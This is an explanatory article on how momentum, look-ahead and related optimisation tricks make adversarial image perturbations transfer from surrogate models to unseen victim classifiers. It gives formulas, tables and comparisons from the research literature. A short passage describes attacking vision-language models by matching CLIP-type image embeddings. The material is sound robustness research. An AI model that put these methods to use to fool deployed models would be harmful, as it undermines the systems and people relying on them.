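# Momentum and gradient replay in transfer-based adversarial attacks

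## What is a transfer attack, and what does momentum do in optimisation?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, but in a way that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer or one the attacker chose. To compute the changes, an attacker normally needs the model's gradients, the derivatives that measure how a small change in each pixel's value would alter the model's error. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes the changes on an open model, the surrogate, and then gives the altered image to a different model, the victim, whose gradients the attacker can't access.

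Models with different architectures, trained on different data, often misclassify the same adversarial image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) treated this as one of the main facts in need of explanation. The usual explanation today is that such models learn similar decision boundaries around a given image. The boundaries still differ, though, and a large share of adversarial images fail on the victim. Researchers who want to test a model's robustness therefore try to raise the transfer success rate, the share of adversarial examples built on surrogates that also fool the victim. Since 2017 most of their methods have included momentum, a technique from numerical optimisation that carries gradients from earlier steps into later ones.

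### What the attacker may change

Attacks on image models usually have a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value on the scale from 0 to 255. The adversarial image $x'$ must satisfy $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $x$ is the original image and the max norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. Every pixel can change by the full ε at once. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments to ε of 16 or less because people see such a change as faint noise, if they see it at all. An ε of 16 has been a common setting since.

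An attack is called white-box when the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and black-box otherwise. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define a black-box attacker as one who can observe only the target's outputs. A pure transfer attack needs even less access, since the attacker can finish the image before seeing any of those outputs.

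An untargeted attack succeeds when the victim model gives any wrong answer. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, that can mean only mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer, and it transfers far less readily. In a test with 1,000 images, the FatFingers team, which came third in the targeted track of a 2017 contest, built targeted images on single models in ten steps and tried them on many other models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the images lowered the other models' accuracy, but those models almost never gave the intended class.

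### One step, many steps, random starts

The simplest attack follows from a calculation on a linear model. Suppose a model multiplies the input by a weight vector $w$ with $n$ entries, and the attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$. The output changes by $w^\top \eta$. Under a max-norm budget of $\varepsilon$, the attacker increases the output most by changing every input entry by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, so $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. These small changes add up to an increase of $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this increase grows with $n$, which is 268,203 for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels.

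A neural network is not linear, but an attacker can treat its loss $J(x, y)$, the measure of error for image $x$ with true label $y$, as linear near the image. The gradient then takes the place of $w$. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

FGSM raised a simple softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9% on handwritten digits, with a budget of a quarter of the brightness range. The linear explanation for the formula has held up less well than the formula itself. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its prediction that an image and its FGSM version lie in the same linear region of a network. The two lay in different regions, and the networks were markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one.

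If the loss bends, it makes sense to take a short step, measure the gradient again and continue. That is the iterative version, I-FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as the "basic iterative method":

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big\}$$

Here α is the step size. Clipping moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the range 0 to 255, to the nearest allowed value. Their step size was 1, and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 20 when ε is 16. A targeted version replaces $y$ with the desired class and the plus sign with a minus, so the image moves towards lower loss for that class.

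Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is close to the same thing. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its step as

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big)$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations and $\Pi$ projects a point back to the nearest one within the budget. For a max-norm budget this projection is just pixel-by-pixel clipping. What PGD adds in their experiments is a random starting point inside the budget, often with many restarts. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) accordingly implements I-FGSM as PGD without the random start.

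Mądry and colleagues also used restarts to study the shape of the loss, running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images of digits and small objects. The runs ended at many different local maxima with very similar loss values, even though the maxima were about as far apart as random points in the budget and nearly at right angles to one another. They concluded that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone, which supports using it to evaluate white-box robustness. The result also suggests a difficulty for transfer attacks, because if the surrogate has many maxima of almost equal height, its loss gives the attacker little help in choosing the one that will also fool another model.

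### Why more steps can transfer worse

Iteration clearly makes an attack more successful on the surrogate, but often makes it less successful on other models. Research on this subject began with that puzzle. The figures below come from three groups that all used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, to build adversarial images and tested them on a related model, Inception v4.

| Measurement | ε | FGSM on surrogate | I-FGSM on surrogate | FGSM on victim | I-FGSM on victim |
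|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, only images that fooled the surrogate | 16 | 100% | 100% | 47% | 33% |
| Kurakin and colleagues, all images | 16 | 65% | 78% | 45% | 42% |
| Dong and colleagues | 16 | 72.3% | 100.0% | 28.2% | 22.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | 15 | 64.6% | 99.9% | 23.5% | 14.8% |

The first two rows come from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), an early report of the effect, and show how much the result depends on which images are counted. The first row counts only images that fooled the surrogate. FGSM fools the surrogate less often, so the images it has left may be easier ones, and this selection could explain part of its 14-point lead. When all images are counted, the lead shrinks to 3 points. These error rates probably also include images that the victim misclassifies without any attack, which would narrow any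 gap between methods.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, avoided both problems by using 1,000 images that all their models classified correctly and counting every one. Ten-step I-FGSM did worse than FGSM in 22 of their 24 pairings of surrogate and victim, and both exceptions had Inception v3 as the victim. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, used nearly twice as many steps, each smaller, and I-FGSM did worse in all 24 pairings. The number of steps does seem to matter, since I-FGSM's success on other models gradually fell as Dong and colleagues raised it from one to ten. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) also reports that one-step FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM with four or more steps. I-FGSM does therefore tend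 to transfer worse than FGSM between these classifiers, but there are exceptions and the size of the gap varies a good deal.

The common explanation is overfitting. Over many steps, the image becomes fitted to peculiarities of the surrogate's parameters that no other model shares. Kurakin and colleagues offered this as a possibility and said they had not studied it further. Xie and colleagues add that FGSM underfits, because its single linear step is too crude to find these peculiarities, and what it does find is shared by more models. The 2023 paper instead assumes that gradients measured close to the clean image are more useful for transfer than those measured far from it. These accounts are compatible, and a falling success curve is not enough to tell which apply. They all suggest the same remedy, which is to take many steps without basing each one on the latest gradient alone.

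### Momentum in ordinary optimisation

Gradient descent minimises a function $f$ by stepping repeatedly against its gradient, $x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha\nabla f(x_k)$. An attack maximises the loss instead, which only changes the sign of the step. Where $f$ forms a long narrow valley, the gradient points mostly across the valley, so large steps bounce between the walls and small steps move very slowly along the floor.

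Polyak (1964), in *Some methods of speeding up the convergence of iteration methods*, gave the classic cure, the heavy-ball method:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \beta(x_k - x_{k-1}) - \alpha\nabla f(x_k)$$

The middle term repeats a fraction β of the previous step. The name "momentum" comes from mechanics. In their Georgia Tech lecture notes, Davenport and Romberg derive the rule from the equation of motion of a particle with mass and friction on the surface $f$, replacing velocity and acceleration with differences between successive positions. Slides from the University of Toronto present the same method with an explicit velocity, $v \leftarrow \beta v - \alpha\nabla f$, which is added to the position. This velocity is a momentum buffer, and β is its decay factor.

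Writing the recursion out shows what the buffer contains. With $g_i$ for the gradient at step $i$,

$$v_k = -\alpha\,\big(g_k + \beta g_{k-1} + \beta^2 g_{k-2} + \dots\big)$$

With β = 0.9, if the gradient is the same at every step, the series adds up to $1/(1-\beta)$, and the method eventually moves ten times as fast as plain gradient descent. If the gradient flips sign each time, the terms nearly cancel and leave $1/(1+\beta)$, or about 0.53 of a plain step. Lecture notes from the University of Minnesota give a similar explanation, that memory averages out the bouncing and speeds up progress where successive directions agree.

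Yurii Nesterov's method of 1983 changes where the gradient comes from. It first moves to the point where momentum alone would carry it, and takes the gradient there:

$$y_k = x_k + \beta_k(x_k - x_{k-1}), \qquad x_{k+1} = y_k - \alpha\nabla f(y_k)$$

If the momentum step is about to overshoot, the gradient at the look-ahead point $y_k$ already points back. For smooth convex functions, and with a suitable schedule for $\beta_k$, Nesterov proved that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/k^2$, whereas the standard guarantee for gradient descent is $1/k$. An attacker cannot rely on this guarantee, because a neural network's loss does not meet these conditions and an attack may last only ten steps. Increasing the surrogate's loss faster also does not necessarily improve transfer.

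### Sums, averages and Adam

There are two common ways to keep a momentum buffer, and papers on attacks use both. One is a fading sum, the other an exponential moving average:

$$s_t = \mu s_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)g_t$$

If the sum and the average both start at zero and use the same decay factor $\beta < 1$, the average is exactly $(1-\beta)$ times the sum, so they point in the same direction and differ only in length. This difference has no effect on an update that uses only the sign of the buffer, but an update that uses the buffer's length, such as the heavy ball, needs a new step size when one is swapped for the other.

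The sum and the moving average behave differently when the decay factor is 1. The sum then gives every gradient equal weight, which is the setting used in MI-FGSM, the attack that introduced momentum to the field. The moving average can't be used this way, because with β = 1 it would give new gradients no weight and stay at zero. The choice of decay factor matters even in a short run. After ten steps with a factor of 1, each gradient has a tenth of the total weight. With a factor of 0.9, the newest has 15% and the oldest 6%. With 0.5, the newest has half and the oldest about a thousandth.

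Adam, the optimiser of Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keeps two moving averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, separately for every coordinate:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad x_t = x_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \delta}$$

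Here $v$ is the average square, no longer a velocity, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The suggested defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Multiplying all gradients by a constant leaves the step almost unchanged, because the constant cancels in the ratio. Kingma and Ba loosely call this ratio a signal-to-noise ratio. When a pixel's gradient is steady, the ratio is close to plus or minus 1 and the pixel moves by about α, much as under a sign update. When the gradient keeps flipping between two opposite values, the ratio settles near 0.05 with the default β₁ and the pixel hardly moves, whereas a sign update would still move it by the full α, however weak the evidence for either direction.

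The divisions by $1-\beta^t$ correct for starting the averages at zero. Without them, Adam's first step at the default settings would be about 3.2 times α instead of α. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that the correction matters more the closer a coefficient is to 1, because the average then takes longer to settle. In a ten-step attack with β₂ = 0.999, the uncorrected average of squares reaches only about 1% of its long-run value by the last step.

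### Patches and embeddings

The early experiments used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Many later surrogates and victims are vision transformers (ViTs), which Google researchers introduced in 2020. A ViT cuts the image into a fixed grid of square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels each, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches. The model turns each patch into a vector, adds information about the patch's position, and passes all the vectors through layers of attention, in which each vector takes in a weighted mixture of the others. The model computes the weights from the vectors, so a change in one patch can affect how the model processes every other patch.

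CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pairs an image encoder, often a ViT, with a text encoder. Training on about 400 million captioned images moved each image's vector closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. The image vector, or embedding, summarises what the image shows without relying on a fixed list of classes.

An attacker who wants to affect a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in free text, has no class label to change. Many such models receive their images through an encoder of the CLIP type, however, so openly available encoders make natural surrogates. The attacker picks a target picture $x_{\mathrm{tar}}$ and raises the similarity between the two embeddings,

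$$\max_{x'}\ \cos\big(f(x'), f(x_{\mathrm{tar}})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $f$ is the image encoder and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The objective is new, but its gradient is still one number per pixel value, and it can enter a momentum buffer in exactly the same way as the gradient of a classification loss.

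## How did momentum enter adversarial attacks, and what did it change?

In 2017, Dong and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Intel Labs China added Polyak's momentum to I-FGSM, creating the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). They wanted to keep I-FGSM's near-certain success on the surrogate without losing transferability as the number of steps grew. MI-FGSM computes no more gradients than I-FGSM and only adds a running sum of them.

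### The update, line by line

The attack starts from the original image with an empty buffer, so $x_0 = x$ and $g_0 = 0$. It divides the budget evenly among $T$ steps, which makes the step size α = ε/T. Each step then consists of two lines:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

In the first line, the attacker takes the gradient at the current image, divides it by its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) and adds the result to μ times the buffer. In the second, every pixel value moves by α in the direction of the buffer's sign. Since α is ε/T, $T$ steps change each pixel value by at most ε, and the image stays within the budget without clipping.

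I-FGSM does not need to divide the gradient by its L1 norm, because it uses only the gradient's sign, which does not depend on length. MI-FGSM adds gradients from several steps together, so their lengths matter, and Dong and colleagues noticed that the scale of the gradients varied from step to step. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, gives one reason to expect this. Its gradient with respect to the model's logits, the raw class scores, is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Every entry is close to zero while the surrogate gives the true class a probability near 1, but the entry for the true class approaches −1 once the image fools the surrogate. Without the division, the gradients from after that point could outweigh the earlier ones. Dividing by the L1 norm scales each new gradient so that the absolute values of its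 entries sum to 1 before it enters the buffer. Dong and colleagues note that any other measure of length would also work.

As in the heavy-ball method, a gradient from $k$ steps ago has weight $\mu^k$ in the buffer, where $\mu$ is the decay factor. With $\mu = 0$, only the newest gradient remains and the method reduces to I-FGSM. With $\mu = 1$, the buffer is the plain sum of all the gradients. Above 1, older gradients have more weight than newer ones. As $\mu$ grows without limit, every step follows the sign of the first gradient, and the attack ends at the same point as FGSM.

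MI-FGSM uses only the sign of the momentum buffer, whereas the heavy-ball method adds the buffer itself to the position. Each pixel therefore moves by α per step regardless of the size of its buffer entry, and momentum can change only the direction of that move.

### A worked example

This example uses ε = 16, four steps of size 4 and μ = 1. For two pixels, the table gives the normalised gradient at each step and how far each attack has moved the pixel from its original value.

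| Step | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM, total change | MI-FGSM, buffer | MI-FGSM, total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (4, 4) | (0.6, 0.4) | (4, 4) |
| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) | (8, 0) | (1.3, 0.1) | (8, 8) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | (12, 4) | (1.9, 0.5) | (12, 12) |
| 4 | (0.7, −0.3) | (16, 0) | (2.6, 0.2) | (16, 16) |

The first pixel's gradient is always positive, so both attacks push it to the limit. The second pixel's gradient keeps changing sign. I-FGSM follows the sign at each step, so its four steps on that pixel cancel out and it ends at (16, 0). In MI-FGSM, the positive gradients slightly outweigh the negative ones, so the momentum buffer for that pixel never drops below zero and the attack ends at (16, 16).

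The second pixel's final buffer entry is only a thirteenth of the first's, yet both pixels have moved equally far. The outcome also depends on μ, because the second pixel's buffer entry at the second step is 0.4μ − 0.3, which is positive only if μ is above 0.75. The same condition applies at the fourth step. With μ = 0.5, MI-FGSM would end at (16, 0) like I-FGSM. For simplicity, the example gives both attacks the same gradients throughout. In a real attack, the two images would differ after the second step, and so would their later gradients.

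### The first results

Dong and colleagues tested MI-FGSM on their 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16, ten steps and μ = 1. Adversarial examples made with MI-FGSM on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 48.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% for FGSM and 22.8% for I-FGSM. The next table gives the transfer success rates (%) for every pair of ordinary classifiers in the study, as FGSM / I-FGSM / MI-FGSM.

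| Surrogate | Victim: Inception v3 | Victim: Inception v4 | Victim: Inception-ResNet v2 | Victim: ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | – | 28.2 / 22.8 / 48.8 | 26.2 / 19.9 / 48.0 | 25.3 / 16.2 / 35.6 |
| Inception v4 | 32.7 / 35.8 / 65.6 | – | 26.6 / 24.7 / 54.9 | 27.2 / 19.3 / 46.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 32.6 / 37.8 / 69.8 | 28.1 / 20.8 / 62.1 | – | 25.8 / 22.8 / 50.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 35.0 / 26.7 / 53.6 | 28.2 / 22.7 / 48.9 | 27.5 / 21.2 / 44.7 | – |

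MI-FGSM had the highest success rate in all twelve pairings. It beat I-FGSM by 19 to 41 percentage points and at least doubled I-FGSM's success rate in ten pairings. It succeeded on at least 98.5% of the images against the surrogates, about the same as I-FGSM. Its success rates were far lower against models with defensive training, at most 26.1% when the attack used a single surrogate.

Three of these four classifiers belong to the Inception family, but others have found similar gains elsewhere. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) generated their adversarial images on ResNet-34 with half the budget, ε = 8. Momentum raised the success rate from 20.6% to 36.8% on Inception v3, and from 8.6% to 17.4% on a small vision transformer. The running time hardly changed (20.9 seconds against 20.7).

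Dong and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. They raised μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and the success rate on each victim rose to a single peak near μ = 1 and then fell. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024) repeated the sweep with a different surrogate, VGG-16, and 10,000 images, and found that 1.0 and 1.2 worked best. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps to ten, MI-FGSM's transfer success stayed high, but I-FGSM's did not. They also varied ε from 1 to 40, with ResNet-152 as the victim. Success grew roughly in proportion to ε for all three attacks, but fastest for MI-FGSM, so it could reach a given success rate with a smaller ε.

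Using ten steps favors momentum, though. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, I-FGSM averaged 36.1% and MI-FGSM 55.6% with ten steps, a gap of 19.5 points. When each attack had its own best settings, the averages were 51.6% and 56.7%, a gap of only 5.1 points. I-FGSM probably did best with very few steps, since adding more made its transfer worse. Much of momentum's advantage in the usual comparison therefore comes from preventing the harm that extra steps do to I-FGSM's transfer. That is still useful, because an attack with very few steps may fail on the surrogate, as FGSM did for more than a quarter of the images on Inception v3.

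### Several surrogates at once

An image that fools several models is more likely to fool another one, so an attacker can also build it on an ensemble of surrogates. Dong and colleagues compared three ways to combine them. Let $l_k$ be the logits of model $k$, $p_k$ its predicted probabilities and $w_k$ its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For true class $y$ the three losses are

$$J_{\mathrm{logits}} = -\log\,\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k l_k(x)\Big)_y$$

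$$J_{\mathrm{predictions}} = -\log \sum_k w_k\, p_k(x)_y, \qquad J_{\mathrm{loss}} = -\sum_k w_k \log p_k(x)_y$$

In each case, the gradient of the combined loss goes into the momentum buffer as before. They attacked three of the four ordinary classifiers, weighted equally, and tested the images on the fourth. With Inception v3 held out, MI-FGSM succeeded on 87.9% of the images when it averaged logits, 83.3% when it averaged predictions and 81.9% when it averaged losses. Averaging logits gave the best transfer for all three attacks and all four held-out models, though for MI-FGSM it beat averaging predictions by less than 5 percentage points.

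They attributed this to the finer detail in logits but didn't test the idea. Another possible reason, based on the formulas, is that averaging the logits gives a higher loss when the models lean towards the same wrong class, whereas averaging the losses gives the same total whether or not they do. An error that several models share may be more likely to appear in another model too.

Using an ensemble of surrogates helped as much as momentum did. Against Inception v3, I-FGSM with three surrogates had a 72.1% success rate, slightly higher than the 69.8% for MI-FGSM with the best single surrogate. Adding momentum to the logit ensembles still raised success rates by 16 to 26 percentage points, depending on the held-out model.

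Targeted attacks remained hard. When crafted on ensembles of six models with ε = 48, three times the usual perturbation limit, MI-FGSM's images made the held-out ordinary classifiers predict the intended class 11% to 18% of the time, compared with 3% to 9% for I-FGSM.

Dong and colleagues entered the combination in a competition that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, and won both the untargeted and targeted attack tracks. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the organisers kept the 5,000 final images secret, ran every attack against every submitted defence, and ranked the attacks by how often they fooled the defences. The perturbation budget ε varied between 4 and 16. Their untargeted entry averaged the logits of eight models, half of them trained to resist adversarial examples, and took ten steps with μ = 1. Their targeted entry used two models and 40 steps when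 ε was below 8, and five models and 20 steps otherwise. The competition was a demanding test against other teams' defences, but it does not isolate the effect of momentum, because rival entries also differed in their surrogates, weights and numbers of steps.

### Steadier steps and poor maxima

Dong and colleagues gave several reasons why momentum might help transfer: steadier steps, escape from poor local maxima, a larger perturbation in the L2 norm, and a parallel with model training. They measured only the steadiness of the steps. The cosine similarity between successive perturbations, averaged over the 1,000 images, was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*. Before accumulation, gradients from different steps had a similarity close to zero,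 but the accumulated directions became much more alike after a few steps.

This confirms that the buffer smooths the path, but not that a smoother path improves transfer. Successive buffers share all their gradients except the newest, so with μ = 1 they would look alike even if the gradients were pure noise. The sweep of μ also suggests that a steady direction is not enough to improve transfer. MI-FGSM with μ well above 1 stays closer to the direction of the first gradient, and FGSM never changes direction, yet both transfer worse than MI-FGSM with μ near 1.

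Wang and colleagues intervened on the early steps, when the buffer is nearly empty. The cosine similarity between the directions at the first and third steps was nearly 0.3 lower than between those at the eighth and tenth. They ran several preliminary steps, then started the real attack from the original image with the buffer already filled. This reduced the difference to less than 0.1. In the retest by Zhang and colleagues, five preliminary steps raised MI-FGSM's average success from 55.6% to 60.7%. Filling the buffer with gradients from five random points near the image raised it further, to 64.4%. Early directions do seem to matter, but both versions also use extra gradients, and averaging more gradients might help for reasons unrelated to how steady the directions are.

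The idea that momentum helps an attack escape poor maxima comes from the shape of decision boundaries. An image may be surrounded by small pockets that one model misclassifies and others do not. According to Dong and colleagues, I-FGSM easily gets trapped in such a pocket, and the steadier direction of MI-FGSM helps carry the image past it. They did not measure how often this happens. A "poor" maximum has to mean one that is peculiar to a single model, not simply one where the surrogate's loss is low, since I-FGSM fools the surrogate almost every time and Mądry and colleagues found that different maxima had very similar loss values.

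Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a more precise version of this idea in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*. They hypothesised that an adversarial image transfers better if the loss around it is flat, meaning that nearby gradients are small. They built images on Inception v3, adding a penalty on the size of the gradient at a random neighbouring point. The penalty raised the average success rate over seven other models by 5.3 points for I-FGSM and 7.2 points for MI-FGSM, so the kind of maximum an attack reaches appears to matter. It is less clear whether momentum reaches flatter maxima. If it did, one would expect the penalty to help MI-FGSM less than I-FGSM, but it helped MI-FGSM more.

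### Larger perturbations

The max norm does not depend on how many pixels change. In the worked example, both attacks stay within ε = 16, but the root mean square change per pixel (RMSE) is 11.3 for I-FGSM and 16 for MI-FGSM. The RMSE is the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. Dong and colleagues mentioned in one sentence that steadier directions make the L2 norm larger and that this might help transfer.

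Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of $\ell_\infty$ Attacks by the $\ell_2$ Norm*, tested that possibility with seven optimisation methods, four surrogates and nine victims. With ε = 16, PGD typically produced an RMSE of about 7 and its momentum version about 12. When they changed the loss to reward a larger RMSE but stopped each attack at the same surrogate loss as before, transfer improved in every case. When they instead stopped every attack at an RMSE of 15, nearly all the methods transferred about equally well. When they equalised only the surrogate loss, momentum did no better than plain gradient descent and produced a smaller RMSE. Their general update uses the gradient without taking its sign, so their momentum method is not quite MI-FGSM. Still, these are the most direct tests of any of the explanations, and they suggest that a good part of momentum's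 usual advantage comes from changing more pixels by larger amounts.

Perturbation size can't be the whole explanation, however, because MI-FGSM beat FGSM in all twelve pairings even though FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε. Dong and colleagues also tested versions of the attacks that limit the L2 norm, in which each step has a fixed L2 length and follows the gradient or the momentum buffer without the sign function. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, the one-step attack reached a success rate of 41.0%, the iterative attack 39.9% and the momentum attack 67.6%. The one-step attack already goes to the edge of the budget, so the momentum attack can't have won by going further and must have chosen a better direction.

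The larger perturbation may also be easier to notice, even when the attacks have the same budget under the max norm. Tao and colleagues measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of a classifier's internal features for two sets of images and is larger when the sets differ more. At the same ε, the distance was 11.7 for I-FGSM and 30.3 for MI-FGSM.

*Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* (2018) attributes I-FGSM's weak transfer to how little it distorts the surrogate's internal features, even when it reduces the surrogate's accuracy to zero. The paper credits momentum with maintaining feature distortion. On this view, a large change in the features matters more for transfer than a large change in the pixels.

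### Transfer as generalisation

The broadest explanation compares building an adversarial image to training a model. The pixels correspond to the model's parameters, the surrogates correspond to the training data, and transfer to a new model corresponds to generalisation to new data. Dong and colleagues argued that momentum and ensembles should therefore help transfer, because momentum and more data usually help a trained model generalise. The comparison is easier to accept for ensembles, since extra surrogates do act as extra data. The argument for momentum depends on a general claim about training that they did not test in their experiments.

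The analogy has at least produced testable predictions. Ge and colleagues began from the finding that models at flat minima of the training loss often generalise better, and their flatness penalty did improve transfer. This result supports using the analogy to develop methods, but it does not explain why momentum in particular works.

A mathematical account in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) starts from interactions, the extra effect of changing two parts of the image together beyond the sum of their separate effects. Its proof that momentum lowers the average interaction rests on a short expansion. Let $g$ be the gradient at the original image and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives there, which describes how the gradient changes as the image moves. After $m$ plain gradient steps of size α, the perturbation is approximately

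$$\delta_{\mathrm{plain}} \approx \alpha m\, g + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 m(m-1)\,Hg$$

If each step instead follows the average of all the gradients so far, which weights them equally as μ = 1 does, the result is

$$\delta_{\mathrm{momentum}} \approx \alpha m\, g + \tfrac{1}{4}\alpha^2 m(m-1)\,Hg$$

The first term is the same, and the second is half as large. The second term contains the surrogate's curvature, which determines how changing one pixel alters the gradient at another. FGSM takes a single large step and has no such term, so momentum lies between FGSM and plain iteration. This is consistent with the sweep of μ and with Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that gradients near the original image are especially useful for transfer.

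The expansion holds only for small perturbations and leaves out the sign function. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022), whose twelve methods include MI-FGSM, also omits the sign, as well as the normalisation of each gradient and the clipping. A real MI-FGSM step moves a pixel by the same amount whether its buffer entry is large or barely above zero, so the exact factor of one half may not hold in practice.

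## Do look-ahead, variance correction and adaptive steps improve on it?

Dong and colleagues suggested that other methods that help trained models generalise might also help adversarial examples transfer, and many researchers have since tried this. The successors to MI-FGSM keep its momentum buffer and change either the gradients that go into it or how the buffer is used to update the image. Some compute one gradient per step, while others compute ten, twenty or more. Averaging more gradients may itself raise the success rate, so a higher rate is not enough to show that an attack makes better use of past gradients.

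### Looking ahead along the buffer

In 2019 Jiadong Lin and four co-authors replaced the heavy-ball rule in MI-FGSM with Nesterov's. Their attack, NI-FGSM, takes the gradient at a point ahead of the current image:

$$x_t^{\mathrm{nes}} = x_t + \alpha\mu\, g_t, \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{\mathrm{nes}}, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^{\mathrm{nes}}, y)\|_1}$$

The image then moves by α in the direction of the buffer's sign, as before. The look-ahead point is used only to compute the gradient, so each step still requires one gradient computation.

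Taken literally, the first formula hardly moves the image, which would make NI-FGSM effectively the same as MI-FGSM. The absolute entries of each normalised gradient sum to 1 over 268,203 pixel values, so the average entry is under four millionths. With ε = 16 and ten steps, α is 1.6, and one accumulated gradient shifts a pixel value by an average of six millionths of a level. Nine gradients in perfect agreement would shift it by 54 millionths. Software that stores pixel values between 0 and 1 as 32-bit numbers would often round away the shift from a single gradient.

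A real look-ahead in a sign-based attack would be far longer. Without a new gradient, the next step would follow the old buffer and move each pixel value by the full 1.6 levels. Dividing each gradient by the mean of its absolute entries instead of their sum gives a jump of about that size. The normalised entries then have an average absolute value of 1, so the jump after one gradient averages 1.6 levels. This choice doesn't affect MI-FGSM, which uses only the buffer's sign, but it greatly changes NI-FGSM's jump, which depends on the buffer's magnitude.

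Two public implementations divide by the mean. One is the version of NI-FGSM in Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks. The other is TensorFlow code in a Chinese-language blog post, *face_adv 论文阅读*, which combines the look-ahead with scaled copies of the image. Neither is the inventors' own code, although Torchattacks describes its version with scaled copies as modified from theirs.

Published results also suggest that the jump was real. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He, 2021) reports that, with images built on Inception v3 under the usual settings, MI-FGSM fooled Inception v4 43.6% of the time and NI-FGSM 51.7%. A shift of a few millionths of a level could hardly produce that difference of 81 images in 1,000. Kun He also co-authored the NI-FGSM paper, so these experiments probably used the original code or something close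 to it.

As a side effect, dividing by the mean makes the jump grow as the buffer fills. With μ = 1, nine gradients that fully agree would give an average jump of 14.4 levels, nearly the whole perturbation budget, while nine unrelated gradients would give roughly 4.8. The image itself moves only 1.6 levels per step, so NI-FGSM evaluates the gradient several steps ahead, further than Nesterov's rule would.

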